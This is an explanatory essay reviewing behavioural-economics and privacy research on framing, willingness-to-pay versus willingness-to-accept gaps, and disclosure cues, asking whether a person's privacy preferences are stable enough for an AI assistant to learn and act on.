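# Are individual privacy preferences stable enough for a system to learn?

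## What would count as a stable privacy preference?

A privacy preference is a person's preference about who may have information about them, such as a phone number, a medical record or a list of purchases, and on what terms. Economists began to model how people make trade-offs about privacy in the late 1970s. Psychologists have since run many experiments on what makes people disclose or withhold information, and computer scientists now build software that tries to learn one person's preferences and act on them. The software only works if those preferences are stable. If a person's answer to "may this restaurant have your number?" depends on which button came first, a program trained on that answer may have learned mostly the effect of button order.

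*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) starts with a person who tells a software assistant to book a table. The restaurant asks for a phone number, which the assistant has on file. The assistant could check with the person first, but people who face such questions all day tire of them and stop paying attention. So it has to predict whether the person would agree, based on what it knows about them. Most people find the request ordinary, but someone who has refused similar requests might still say no, so general social norms are not enough to predict that person's answer.

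A *disclosure decision* is the choice to share or withhold a piece of personal information. A *user model* is the assistant's stored or inferred description of the person, which it uses to predict their decisions or to decide for them. In the system that Flemings and colleagues built, the core of the user model is a list of past requests, each of which the person judged "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Other systems summarize the history in a few numbers.

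### Preferences as functions

A *utility function* represents a person's ranking of options by giving each one a number, such that the person chooses the option with the highest number. The textbook *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) describes a rational individual as someone who has a preference relation over the possible options, knows which are available, and picks the best of those. A *reward function* is the numerical score that a learning system infers or is given, and is then optimized to increase. A designer who trains an assistant on someone's choices usually hopes that the assistant's reward function will match that person's utility function.

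Real people do not answer the same question the same way every time, so most models add an element of chance. In the *logit choice model* the probability of choosing an option rises smoothly with its utility advantage. For two options, sharing and withholding, with utilities *U*(share) and *U*(withhold), the formula is:

$$P(\text{share}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U(\text{share}) - U(\text{withhold}))}}$$

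If the two utilities are equal, the person shares half the time. If the utility of sharing is higher by 1, the probability of sharing is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 88%. This two-option version is also called the Bradley-Terry model. Some earlier privacy assistants used logistic regression, which is the same formula with the utility difference written as a weighted sum of features, such as the requesting app and the permission requested.

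Suppose a person's advantage for sharing is 1, and we ask them the same thing on two occasions. If chance enters independently each time, the formula implies that the two answers will differ in about 39% of such pairs, even though the utility function has not changed. A single reversal is therefore weak evidence of an unstable preference. Better evidence would be a change in how often people say yes when we vary only something that ought not to matter. The hard part is specifying what ought not to matter, which requires a way to describe requests.

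### Five parameters of a request

The usual vocabulary comes from *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy as information flowing according to the norms of its setting. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow of information by five parameters. At the restaurant they take these values:

- data type: a phone number
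- subject, the person whom the information is about: the diner
- sender: the assistant, acting for the diner
- recipient: the restaurant
- transmission principle, the condition under which the information passes: to complete a reservation

The last parameter is the least familiar. Nissenbaum's examples of it include consent, confidentiality, legal compulsion and sale. A diner may be glad to give a restaurant a phone number to confirm a table but appalled to learn that the restaurant sells it, even though the first four parameters of the original disclosure are the same in both cases.

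Nissenbaum insists that a description of an information flow give all five parameters. Her survey work with Kirsten Martin found that people read incomplete descriptions in different ways, so two respondents who seem to disagree about a practice may have pictured different recipients. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), which applies the theory to AI companies that refer users' conversations to the authorities, concludes that changing even one parameter creates a different flow, and whether it is justified must be asked again. It is an open question whether five is the right number. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has argued for a sixth parameter, for how the data is used, and Nissenbaum says she is increasingly persuaded. Flemings and colleagues instead treat purpose as part of the transmission principle, which is enough for the restaurant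 example.

Nissenbaum's theory, however, concerns the norms of a society or social setting, and an individual may want more or less privacy than those norms provide. The five parameters can describe what someone is asking for, but they don't determine how a particular person will reply.

### Circumstances and frames

The *circumstances* of a disclosure are everything that changes what it does: the data, the recipient, the purpose and the conditions. A fixed utility function can take all of these as inputs. The *Privacy* section of *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research, points out that many people would not mind their doctor passing their health records to another doctor but would object to the doctor selling them to a marketing company. Their preferences can still be stable, because the same function can rate the first flow high and the second low. *A Generative Model of Contextual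 Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) offers a finer contrast. A shopper whose online purchase requires a delivery address has good reason to give it to the retailer's delivery team and refuse it to the marketing team, even though the address and the purchase are the same.

A *frame* is a feature of how a choice is presented that doesn't change the choice's consequences. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, describe it as observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects the choice. Their examples include the order of names on a ballot and the option that an online shop marks as the default. They write a choice problem as a pair (*A*, *f*), where *A* is the set of options and *f* is the frame. An ordinary utility function depends only on *A*, so it can't fit a person whose choice from the same *A* changes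 with *f* by more than chance would explain.

*What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) represents preferences over wealth and privacy with a utility function *u*(*w*, *p*), where each can be high (+) or low (−). Suppose the restaurant takes $2 off the bill for diners who leave a number. One booking page starts with the number withheld and offers $2 off for adding it. Another starts with the number included at the lower price and lets the diner remove it for $2 more. A diner on the first page shares the number if *u*(*w*+, *p*−) is greater than *u*(*w*−, *p*+). A diner on the second page leaves it in place under the same condition, because both pages offer the same two outcomes, being $2 richer with less privacy or $2 poorer with more. No single *u* can therefore account for someone who withholds the number on the first page but leaves it in place on the second.

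If every feature of a decision goes into the description of the options, past choices can't guide predictions about new ones. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) explain in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that each option would then occur in only one decision, so a preference function could fit every past choice but predict no others. This limits how far we can explain away inconsistent choices by making the presentation part of the option, for example by treating "sharing from a page with the number already filled in" as a different option from "sharing from a blank page".

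Their test for which features count as part of a preference suits an assistant unusually well, although they had a government planner in mind. A feature counts if it still applies when somebody else chooses on the person's behalf. If a planner must give someone a red car or a green one, the colour means the same whoever chooses, so the person's own choice between colours is a useful guide. Conditions that belong to the act of choosing do not carry over in this way. At the restaurant, the recipient and the purpose are the same whether the diner or the assistant answers. The order of the buttons doesn't count, because the assistant may never see any buttons. If a utility function depended on the layout, the assistant couldn't use it until somebody decided which layout to imagine.

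The line is not always clear, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may draw it in different places. The time of choice is one of their difficult cases. A person may favour one option a day ahead and the other when the moment comes, and the choices alone do not show which should count. Presentation can also convey information. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue that logically equivalent descriptions can give the listener different information, since people choose their words for reasons. A diner who finds the number box already filled in might infer that most customers leave a number, or that the restaurant will need to ring. If the inference is reasonable, the diner is responding to a belief about circumstances, and the experimenter has varied more than the frame.

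McKenzie and colleagues also question whether people must have a complete ranking. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 with no exact figure in mind, and within that range different frames can lead to different choices without any of them being a mistake. This seems right as a defence of the person, but it is less help to the assistant's designer, who wanted one number and now has a range in which the choice depends on the frame. A learning system that relies on a fixed function will have trouble representing a framing effect whether or not the effect is irrational.

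### Four kinds of stability

"Stable" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another.

| Sense | Test | Failure at the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer under different frames | Change only the presentation. Does the answer hold? | Yes when "share" is the first button, no when it is the second |
| Coherence across choices | Can one ranking account for all the choices together? | Would rather give a phone number than an email address, an email address than a home address, and a home address than a phone number |
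| Same answer later | Ask the identical question again after an interval. Does the answer hold? | Yes in March, no in June |
| Regular pattern across circumstances | Do the recipient, data and purpose predict the answer? | Yes to one restaurant and no to the next, with no difference between them that would explain it |

The coherence example fails *transitivity*, the condition that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. For purchases made on a budget, economists have a more precise test, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). It requires that the choices contain no cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in which at least one preference is strict. Afriat's theorem of 1967 shows that a set of purchases meets this condition if and only if it could have come from maximising one continuous, increasing utility function, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024)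 explain in their survey.

Passing one test is weak evidence of passing the others. A diner who always presses the first button will give the same answer every month as long as booking sites keep "share" on top, so the assistant's log will look consistent until a site changes its page. The person with the circular ranking in the table might repeat it every month and under every layout. Someone else might answer coherently under any layout, then read about a data breach and become stricter overnight. That person had a clear preference on both days, but it changed. A diner can also have a firm, coherent ranking with no visible pattern. They may always accept one restaurant and refuse its neighbour for private reasons, and their history would be useless for predicting their answer to a third.

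Some people keep the same pattern of preferences but change their answers when a request is reworded. Suppose someone agrees to 80% of requests from doctors and 30% from advertisers on one form, and to 60% and 10% on a reworded form. A system can safely learn that this person is more willing to agree to requests from doctors than from advertisers, but not how willing they are, unless somebody can say which form counts.

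The four senses of stability matter to an assistant for different reasons. One ordinary utility function can represent a person's choices only if they are stable in the first two senses, allowing for some chance variation. The third determines how long a function learned today stays accurate. The assistant needs the fourth whenever a request is new to the person, which is most of the time for restaurant bookings.

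### Where the question came from

Early economic writers on privacy, such as Richard Posner and George Stigler, treated concealment as deliberate and rational. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein observe that most of the neoclassical work that followed assumed informed consumers with stable privacy preferences. On that assumption, people's choices show what they want, a principle called *revealed preference*. *Privacy and Behavioral Economics* (Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein, 2022) sets out, and then disputes, the argument that people must put a low value on privacy because technologies for sharing information have been enormously successful and technologies for protecting it have not.

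Surveys repeatedly found that people professed great concern about their data and then handed it over for small rewards. This mismatch became known as the *privacy paradox*, a name that the review *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour* (2015) credits to Brown in 2001 and to Norberg and colleagues in 2007. One explanation is that a general attitude and a particular decision need not conflict, because they answer different questions. A person may care a great deal about privacy and still think a restaurant booking worth a phone number. Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein find this only partly satisfying, because gaps also appear where the concern and the behaviour closely match in subject. In one study of social media users, 48% of those most worried about strangers learning their sexual orientation had made it public online. Even so, such a gap does not by itself show that a preference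 fails any of the four tests. It may reflect a strong wish to be open that outweighs a real worry, or ignorance of who can see a profile.

*What is privacy worth?*, by Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, makes a different claim. It conjectures that privacy preferences themselves "may not be as stable or as internally consistent" as the standard economic view assumes, because the harm from losing privacy is so hard to measure. It is difficult to say how bad it is for a stranger to know what one bought yesterday, and even when the harm can be measured in money, its size, timing and likelihood are usually uncertain. People unsure of what they stand to lose may rely on whatever cues they find in the question, including those irrelevant to the outcome. The three researchers tested this at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh by offering shoppers a choice between two gift cards.

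## How much does the way of asking change the price people put on their data?

Acquisti and colleagues ran the gift-card experiment on three weekend days, at the entrances of two women's clothing stores. Research assistants who did not know the hypotheses asked women on their way in to fill out a short survey about spending money in return for a gift card. The survey was only a believable reason to hand out the cards. On her way out, each shopper printed her name on a receipt, and the assistant then addressed her by name so she knew the researchers had it. The assistants avoided words such as "privacy" and "tracked". 349 women took part.

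Most of the shoppers chose between the same two Visa cards. One held $10, and the researchers promised not to link the shopper's name to what she bought with it. The other held $12, and they told her they would. Some shoppers received one card first and then an offer to swap it for the other. Others chose from a single sheet describing both cards, and for these shoppers the researchers varied only which card came first.

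| How the choice began | Ended with the $10 anonymous card | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper received the $10 anonymous card, could swap | 37 of 71 | 52.1% |
| Free choice, anonymous card first on the sheet | 35 of 83 | 42.2% |
| Free choice, $12 identified card first on the sheet | 16 of 60 | 26.7% |
| Shopper received the $12 identified card, could swap | 6 of 62 | 9.7% |

A further group chose between a $10 identified card and a $12 anonymous one. Nearly all (95.7%) took the anonymous card, which was both more private and worth more, so few shoppers can have misunderstood the task. Swapping cards also took little extra effort, since both bins of cards were within arm's reach and even shoppers who kept their first card had to tick a box to confirm it.

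The starting card moved the share choosing anonymity by 42 percentage points, far more than chance would produce in groups of this size. The order of the options on the sheet moved it by about 15 points, but that result is weak evidence on its own (*p* = 0.056, and about 0.10 after controlling for age). Acquisti and colleagues had predicted the order effect, reasoning that people may infer that the first option they read about is the more valuable one.

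### Two prices for the same privacy

The women who started with the anonymous card were in effect deciding whether to sell their purchase data for $2. Their *willingness to accept* (WTA) is the least money for which they would give up the anonymity they had. The women who started with the other card were deciding whether to buy anonymity for $2, and their *willingness to pay* (WTP) is the most they would give for it. If *u* is a shopper's utility for money and privacy, with *p*⁺ for an anonymous card and *p*⁻ for an identified one, the two prices solve these equations:

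$$u(10 + \text{WTA},\; p^-) = u(10,\; p^+) \qquad\qquad u(12 - \text{WTP},\; p^+) = u(12,\; p^-)$$

Ordinary economic theory allows the two prices to differ a little, because someone who is richer may value privacy more. But at exactly $2, both groups choose between the same two outcomes, as the diners did on the two booking pages, so wealth can't explain a difference. The women may value privacy differently, but the researchers assigned the starting cards at random, so about the same share of each group should end up with the anonymous card. For example, someone who values anonymity at 50 cents takes the $12 card whichever card she started with. Chance variation of the kind in the logit model can't explain a gap between the groups either, because it would affect both alike.

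The usual explanation for such a gap is *loss aversion*, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Suppose that losses count double. A shopper who has the anonymous card will keep it if she values anonymity at more than $1, because losing it counts double against the $2 she would gain. A shopper who has the $12 card will give it up only if she values anonymity at more than $4, because the $2 she would lose counts as $4. Shoppers who value anonymity at between $1 and $4 will therefore keep whichever card they have. About 42% of the shoppers would have to be in that range to match the figures from the mall.

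To compare privacy with other goods, Acquisti and colleagues turned the two shares into averages. They assumed that a woman valued anonymity at exactly $2 if she ended with the anonymous card and at nothing if she ended with the other. This gives a mean WTA of $1.04, a mean WTP of $0.19 and a ratio of 5.47. In a review by John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell, the average ratio for ordinary private goods is 2.92. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) cites this comparison to support the claim that the gap is larger for privacy than for any other good, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the experiment the cleanest demonstration of why legal consent rests on a false picture of behaviour.

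The ratio deserves less weight than the shares it is calculated from. Under those assumptions, it is one share divided by the other. If the women who took the $12 card valued anonymity at $1 instead of nothing, the same choices would give a ratio of about 1.4, and a single choice at $2 isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. The shares don't depend on such an assumption. They suggest that roughly four in ten women would have ended up with a different card if they had started with the other one.

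### Changing the stakes

In an earlier working paper, Acquisti and colleagues described several follow-up surveys in which people only imagined receiving the cards. For each choice, one group imagined starting with the card that held less money and the other with the card that held more.

| Advantage of the card with less money | Extra money on the other card | Chose less money, having started with that card | Chose less money, having started with the other |
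|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases stay private | $0.25 | 72.5% | 47.8% |
| Purchases stay private | $2 | 60.0% | 33.3% |
| Purchases stay private | $4 | 60.0% | 41.5% |
| Purchases stay private | $15 | 30.8% | 19.5% |
| Location stays private for a day | $6 | 64.1% | 35.9% |
| Works online as well as in the mall | $2 | 42.2% | 33.3% |

People do respond to the price. Few turn down $15, and at that level the remaining gap could be due to chance. The gap also appears for location data, which suggests that it isn't specific to shopping records. The last row shows, for comparison, a feature unrelated to privacy, for which the researchers found no significant effect of the starting card. That row doesn't support much of a conclusion, since it rests on 102 people and the difference is in the usual direction.

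The $2 and $4 surveys, which the researchers ran with 240 people in hospital cafeterias, also asked whether each person would make the same choice if the cards held slightly more or less. Someone who prefers a private $10 card to a trackable $12 one, and would still prefer it at $9 but not at $8, values the privacy at between $3 and $4. The distribution of valuations was mostly U-shaped, and the most common valuation was either under 25 cents or over $11, depending on the group. When the researchers replaced privacy with an IKEA umbrella, the answers of 82 people formed a single peak. The published article doesn't include the U-shape. Some of the upper peak may come from the method, since the top bracket includes everyone above $11, and hardly anyone would value an umbrella that sells for $2 or $3 that highly. Lin (2021), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, found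 low averages with a long tail of high valuations, which is consistent with a wide spread but doesn't require a second peak.

If people's valuations really are either very low or very high, loss aversion has trouble explaining the gap. A valuation of ten cents stays below $2 and one of $15 stays above it, even when doubled or halved, so people at the extremes should choose the same card whichever one they start with. Yet valuations shifted with the imagined starting card and were lower among people who began without privacy. That looks more like people forming a different valuation than applying a loss penalty to a fixed one, though a hypothetical survey of this size can't settle it.

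### Asking people to name a figure

*When 25 Cents is too much* (Grossklags and Acquisti, 2007) had already compared selling data with paying to protect it. The experimenters seated 47 participants, mostly students, facing each other in a conference room, gave them a quiz and recorded their weight. Each participant then made two choices for real money. In one, the experimenters offered a fixed sum for permission to announce the participant's quiz score or weight to the room. In the other, they would announce the remaining item unless the participant paid them the same sum. The sum was $1 for some groups and 25 cents for the rest. Four of the 47 refused to sell, and one of the 47 paid for protection. Because almost everyone chose the money both times, the results don't show whether people put different prices on selling their data and protecting it.

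The gap appeared when participants named hypothetical prices. On average, they wanted $7.06 to reveal their quiz score and would pay $0.80 to protect it. For their number of past sexual partners, the averages were $2,291 and $12.10. A few very large demands raised these averages, but the median difference between a person's two prices was $2 for the quiz score and $6 for sexual partners. About a third of the participants also named a price for the quiz score that contradicted the real choice they had just made, and this happened more often when they had been selling.

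In an earlier auction run by Bernardo Huberman and colleagues, people asked an average of $74.06 to reveal their weight. In the conference room, 24 of 26 people sold theirs for $1 or less. The auction's participants were older and more varied, but Grossklags and Acquisti suspect that the method mattered more. The auction's instructions mentioned a $100 ceiling, and people with no price in mind may have started from that number.

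The largest survey, *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (Winegar and Sunstein, 2019), questioned 2,416 Americans. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep data private but would demand $80, 16 times as much, to allow access to it. People also demanded more when the survey made them think of health data rather than demographic data, which could be sensible, since the two have different uses. Winegar and Sunstein attribute the gap between the two prices to poor information and behavioural biases, and advise policymakers to give little or no attention to either figure. *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?* (Svirsky, 2018) doubts that ignorance fully explains the inconsistency.

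Researchers can also infer a price from gambles. Frik and Gaudeul (2018), in *An experimental method for the elicitation of implicit attitudes to privacy risk*, photographed 148 students in Trento and asked for their opinions on subjects such as abortion and illegal immigration. The students then chose repeatedly between a safe payment and a lottery with a 30% chance that the experimenter would reveal their name, photo and opinions to the room. Suppose a student is indifferent between a safe €4.90 and a €5.50 payment that carries this risk. If the student is neutral about risk, the extra €0.60 for a 30% chance of exposure implies a price of €0.60 / 0.3 = €2 for exposure itself.

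The lottery method gave an average price of €2.50, excluding the tenth of students whose price it could not determine, most of whom never took the gamble. Asked directly, the students gave an average willingness to accept (WTA) of €16.10 and an average willingness to pay (WTP) of €1.90. The order of the tasks also mattered. Among students who faced purely monetary lotteries first, 36% then behaved as if they placed almost no value on avoiding exposure, compared with 25% of those who faced the privacy lotteries first. Frik and Gaudeul suggest that a series of monetary choices leaves people thinking about money.

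### Hypothetical and real prices

Most of the very large ratios come from people who were not going to receive or pay anything. Tan, Sharif and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Realistic Privacy Valuations*, tested how much this affects the prices people set. They asked 434 people to price seven items, such as a phone number or an occupation, for sale to six kinds of buyer. Two groups believed the market was already running and would pay them. Both also had to sign in with their Google accounts, one before setting prices and the other afterwards. Three other groups knew no sale would take place.

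Prices were not generally higher in the hypothetical groups, and the largest average difference the researchers' model predicted for any item was a factor of 1.6. About 40% of the people assigned to the realistic groups dropped out, against about 9% in the others, which weakens the comparison. But if the most protective people left, the realistic prices should have looked too low, and the researchers would have seen a larger difference than they did. In the cafeterias, a third of the people said they would give up $2 for privacy, while a tenth of the shoppers in the mall actually did. This is only a hint that hypothetical questions exaggerate willingness to pay, because the two studies involved different people in different places.

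Signing in first lowered some prices. People who had already handed over their Google details asked about $9.20 for their phone number, while those who had not yet done so asked $13.82. The price of home addresses fell less, and most other prices did not fall. But the average ranking of the items was the same in every group and for every buyer. From least to most valuable, it was: gender, age, relationship status, occupation, email address, home address, phone number. This ranking would be much steadier for a system to learn than dollar prices. However, nobody in the study paid to protect data, so it is unknown whether the ranking would stay the same if people were paying for privacy instead of selling their data.

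### Mugs, trees and privacy

Gaps between WTA and WTP also occur for goods other than data. In the classic demonstration, people given either a mug or a pen mostly decline to trade it for the other. Horowitz and McConnell's review covers 45 studies of goods ranging from chocolates to nuclear waste repositories. The ratios for privacy are at the high end, but Grossklags and Acquisti mention a study in which households wanted up to 20 times as much to accept fewer trees in a park as they would pay for more, which is evidence against the claim that privacy has the largest gap of any good.

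Privacy is more like the trees than the mug. A mug has a market price to guide people, and someone who sells one can buy another. People rarely see a separate price for their data, because they give it up as part of another deal, such as a pharmacy loyalty card, and they can't buy back a secret. Shane Frederick, a marketing professor, also suggested to Loewenstein that sellers name high prices to signal that their dignity is not for sale, while buyers name low ones because they refuse to accept that they should have to pay for full privacy. If he is right, part of the gap is a protest about who owns the data, and the buying and selling questions differ in more than wording.

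Economists also disagree about whether the general effect is real. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued in 2005 that it comes from participants misunderstanding the task, and that anonymity, proper incentives, training and practice together remove it. Roth replied, in Grossklags and Acquisti's summary, that in 10 of 25 studies the gap appeared or disappeared when experimenters changed the good but kept the method. In *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (2023), Chapman, Dean and colleagues found the gap again for lotteries, using real incentives and 4,000 American adults. They also found little evidence linking it to loss aversion, the standard explanation.

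Acquisti and colleagues answer Plott and Zeiler by pointing out that people make real privacy choices once, without training, and usually on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. This is a fair reply about how people behave, but it is less convincing about what they want, because a gap that disappears with practice would suggest that practised answers are the better guide. A system that learns from everyday consent screens would be learning from unpractised answers.

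No one seems to have directly replicated the mall experiment with real cards and new shoppers. The follow-ups come from the original team, and the other studies vary the data, the payment and the method all at once. Recent work tends to measure one side of the gap. In *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025), offering people money for their X data, rather than asking them to donate it, raised the share willing to provide it by 12 to 25 percentage points. Suggesting a higher price did not raise that share further, and none of the variations significantly changed the price people asked for.

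*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who chose AI personalization were willing to overpay for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. Earlier studies had mostly found a low willingness to pay for privacy. The label removed all uncertainty about whether the protection would work, and participants could easily calculate what a leak would cost them. Outside the laboratory, people can rarely be sure of getting the privacy they pay for, so some of their reluctance to pay may be a reasonable response to that uncertainty, which a fixed utility function could represent. Uncertainty does not explain the result of the mall experiment, because the same researchers made everyone the same promise about the same card.

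## Which cues make people disclose more or less?

Most requests for personal information are questions, which people can answer, dodge or lie about. Researchers usually can't check the answers, so they randomly assign people to groups and ask each group the same questions in a different way. If the groups are large, about the same share of each will have cheated on their taxes or used drugs. When one group admits to more, the way of asking is the likely cause.

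### The wording of the question and the look of the page

John, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2011), in *Strangers on a Plane*, ran four experiments of this kind. In the first, 890 visitors to the *New York Times* website took a quiz called "Test Your Ethics", and 88% gave an email address at the start. The quiz listed 16 behaviours, nine of which were intrusive to ask about. One group answered yes or no to whether they had done each one. The other group rated how unethical each behaviour was on one of two identical scales, one for people who had ever done it and one for people who never had. Using the first scale was therefore an indirect way of admitting to the behaviour.

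On the intrusive items, the average admission rate was 19% with the direct question and 24% with the indirect one. For cheating on a tax return, the rates were 13% and 22%. The method made no significant difference for tame items such as littering. Both versions collected the same facts for the same researchers, so they differed almost entirely in framing. Part of the rise may be error, because some readers may have clicked on the wrong scale, which would inflate admissions to rare behaviours.

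The other three experiments varied the look of the page. In the first, students at Carnegie Mellon University answered 15 intrusive questions on laptops around the campus. One version of the page carried the university's crest and the title "Carnegie Mellon University Executive Council Survey on Ethical Behaviors". Another had a cartoon devil and the title "How BAD Are U???" in red. A plain version had the title "Survey of Student Behaviors". The later experiments compared only the crest and devil versions.

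| Participants | Admissions, page with crest | Admissions, page with devil | Average ratio across questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 students | 17% | 28% | 1.98 |
| 160 students, partly different questions | 26% | 33% | 1.52 |
| About 330 people on two campuses | 29% | 33% | 1.17 |

The ratios make the effect look larger than the percentages do, because they give rare admissions as much weight as common ones. In the first row, admissions to secretly watching someone undress rose from 4.7% to 19.7%, a fourfold increase. The effect shrank from each row to the next. The last row comes from the largest sample and uses the same questions as the first, so the true effect is probably nearer to 4 points than 11. The same team produced all three results.

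In John and colleagues' study, the devil page drew more admissions even though it looked riskier. Thirty other students rated it much less secure for sending sensitive information, so respondents who cared most about security should have admitted less on it. John and colleagues argue that the page was in fact riskier, but the same researchers ran every version, and the opening screen told students so.

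Besides the security risk, a student who sees the university crest and the words "Executive Council" might reasonably wonder whether administrators will read about the marijuana sales. The plain page is some evidence against this explanation. Its admission rate was 21%, not significantly higher than the rate for the page with the crest and significantly lower than the rate for the page with the devil. But the plain page also looked like an ordinary university survey, so its look may still have affected who students thought would read their answers.

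The last experiment is harder to explain in that way. Before the survey, some participants practised telling phishing emails from ordinary spam, while the rest sorted pictures of fish into endangered and not endangered. The figures in the last row of the table come from the people who sorted fish. Those who had looked for phishing made similar numbers of admissions on the two pages. The phishing task may well have made them think about privacy, which the devil page otherwise kept out of mind, but it taught them nothing about who was running the survey. The interaction between task and page only just reached statistical significance.

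### Feeling in control

People who feel in control of a risk tend to worry about it less, as drivers do compared with airline passengers. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein tested whether the same applies to personal information. They told 132 students that their answers to a 40-question survey would become profiles on a new campus networking site. About half heard that the site would publish every profile, and the rest heard that it would publish a random half. The first group answered 80.8% of the intrusive questions, while the second answered 61.5%, even though their profiles were half as likely to be published.

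The researchers interpret the lottery as a loss of control. It also changed the consequences of answering, so it was a change in circumstances. Halving the chance of publication halves both the benefits and the harms of a profile, and in the logit choice model a smaller advantage moves choices towards 50%. An answer rate of 80.8% corresponds to a utility advantage of 1.44 for answering. Half that advantage gives a rate of 67%, which accounts for most of the fall without any change in preferences. This can't be the full explanation, because the same calculation predicts a similar fall for innocuous questions, and answers to those fell less. Brandimarte and colleagues also found that students facing the lottery wrote about as much as other students in reply to open-ended questions, so they do not seem to have lost interest in the profile.

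A second study, with 200 students, also varied the audience. Some students heard that only other students would see the site, and others that faculty would see it too. Adding the faculty clearly reduced answers to intrusive questions among students facing the lottery, but had little effect on those certain of publication, who should have cared more about a larger audience. Lost benefits do not explain this result. Brandimarte and colleagues suggest that people who attend to whether their information will be published pay less attention to who will see it.

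Their third study comes closest to testing framing. In it, 134 students answered ten questions about matters such as stealing and drug use, for publication in a research bulletin. For one group, answering a question automatically gave permission to publish the answer. Other groups had to tick a box to give permission, either once for the whole survey or separately for each question. The share of answers that students both gave and released was about 25 percentage points higher with a single box than in the first group, and 36 points higher with a box for each question.

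Every student could prevent publication by not answering. The boxes added the option of answering privately, but everyone who had a single box ticked it to allow publication. Those whom the researchers also asked for permission to publish their age, gender and country of birth all agreed to that too. An option that no one takes should not alter a choice between the remaining ones. The boxes may have given students some information by suggesting that the researchers were careful with data, but that was no reason to release details that made the students easier to identify. The groups had about 33 people each, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

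### The order of options and the effort of choosing

In *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) studied a real choice. In 2014 a student club offered every undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) $100 in Bitcoin. The 3,108 students who signed up had to choose one of four digital wallets to hold it. Some wallets worked like banks and could keep transactions off Bitcoin's public ledger, but the companies running them saw everything, and the government might too. Electrum, an open-source wallet, involved no company and was harder for the government to track, but it recorded every transaction publicly under a pseudonym.

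The sign-up page listed the wallets in random order. When a bank-like wallet came first, 78% of students chose one, compared with 65% when it came lower down. Electrum was chosen by 12% when it came first and 8% otherwise. Half of the students also saw a table comparing the wallets' privacy, security and convenience, but the order still affected their choices. It had just as much effect on students who had said privacy was important to them.

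The 13-point difference is close to the 15-point effect of order in the gift-card experiment, and is very unlikely to be chance in a sample this large. Students might have taken the first wallet as the organisers' recommendation, but the order changed nothing about the wallets. If the order only ever drew students towards whatever came first, about 87% would have chosen the same type of wallet either way. It is less clear how much their choices reveal about privacy, because the bank-like wallets also had a mobile app and made it easy to convert Bitcoin into dollars.

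To map friendships on campus, the organisers of the same study asked students for their friends' email addresses, and they offered half of the students a free pizza for answering a second request. Nearly all students gave addresses even without pizza, although Wong (2017) wrote in Stanford's account of the research that an overwhelming majority chose pizza over their friends' privacy. Among students who received both requests, 5% entered only invalid addresses without the pizza offer and 2.5% did so with it.

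Athey and colleagues correctly describe this as a fall of about half in the number of students who protected their friends, but it amounts to only one student in 40. The requests also differed in other ways. One asked for five friends whose Bitcoin addresses the student would like to know, and the other asked for three friends to share a pizza with. The pizza was a payment, and sharing it gave the request a purpose. Both are part of the circumstances in which students were asked. In the journal version, *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) maintain that giving people more information about privacy does not stop them from acting against their stated preferences. The wallet results support that claim better than the pizza results do.

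*Designing Consent*, a field experiment that randomized the design of websites' cookie banners, found that users accepted all cookies more than half the time when the design did not steer them. Hiding an option behind extra clicks strongly shifted users towards whatever was easier to reach. Those clicks take time, so hiding an option makes it take a little more effort to choose, as well as changing how it is presented. Many users dismissed the banner without choosing, so the default applied.

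The effect of a default setting can look like a user preference. Acquisti and colleagues describe a long-running study of Facebook profiles in which the share that publicly showed a high school declined for several years, then roughly doubled between 2009 and 2010 after Facebook changed the default for that field. A program that learned from those profiles would have wrongly attributed the increase to a change in users' preferences.

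### Notices, reminders and reassurance

Privacy law relies heavily on telling people what will happen to their data, and clear information can change what they do. Acquisti and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people used their own credit cards to buy batteries or a sex toy through a special search engine. When it showed only prices, most bought from the cheapest seller. When it also showed how well each seller protected their data, in an easily compared form, most paid about 5% more for better protection. People with a stable preference for privacy would respond to the added information in this way.

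Privacy notices can also affect people in ways that have little to do with their content. *Sleights of Privacy* (Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues, 2013) found that a notice's effect depended on what people compared it with, even when the actual risk stayed the same. In another experiment by Adjerid and colleagues, simple distractions weakened a notice's effect without changing the risk.

Adjerid, Peer and Acquisti studied the comparison effect in a larger project, *Beyond the Privacy Paradox* (2018), and explain the design in *The paradox of wanting privacy but behaving as if it didn’t matter*. Participants completed two surveys. In the first, the researchers told some participants that their answers would be linked to their email address, left unencrypted and shared with outsiders. They told others the opposite on all three points. In the second survey, everyone received the same intermediate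 protection, with no link to an email address but no encryption either. Protection therefore improved for the first group and worsened for the second.

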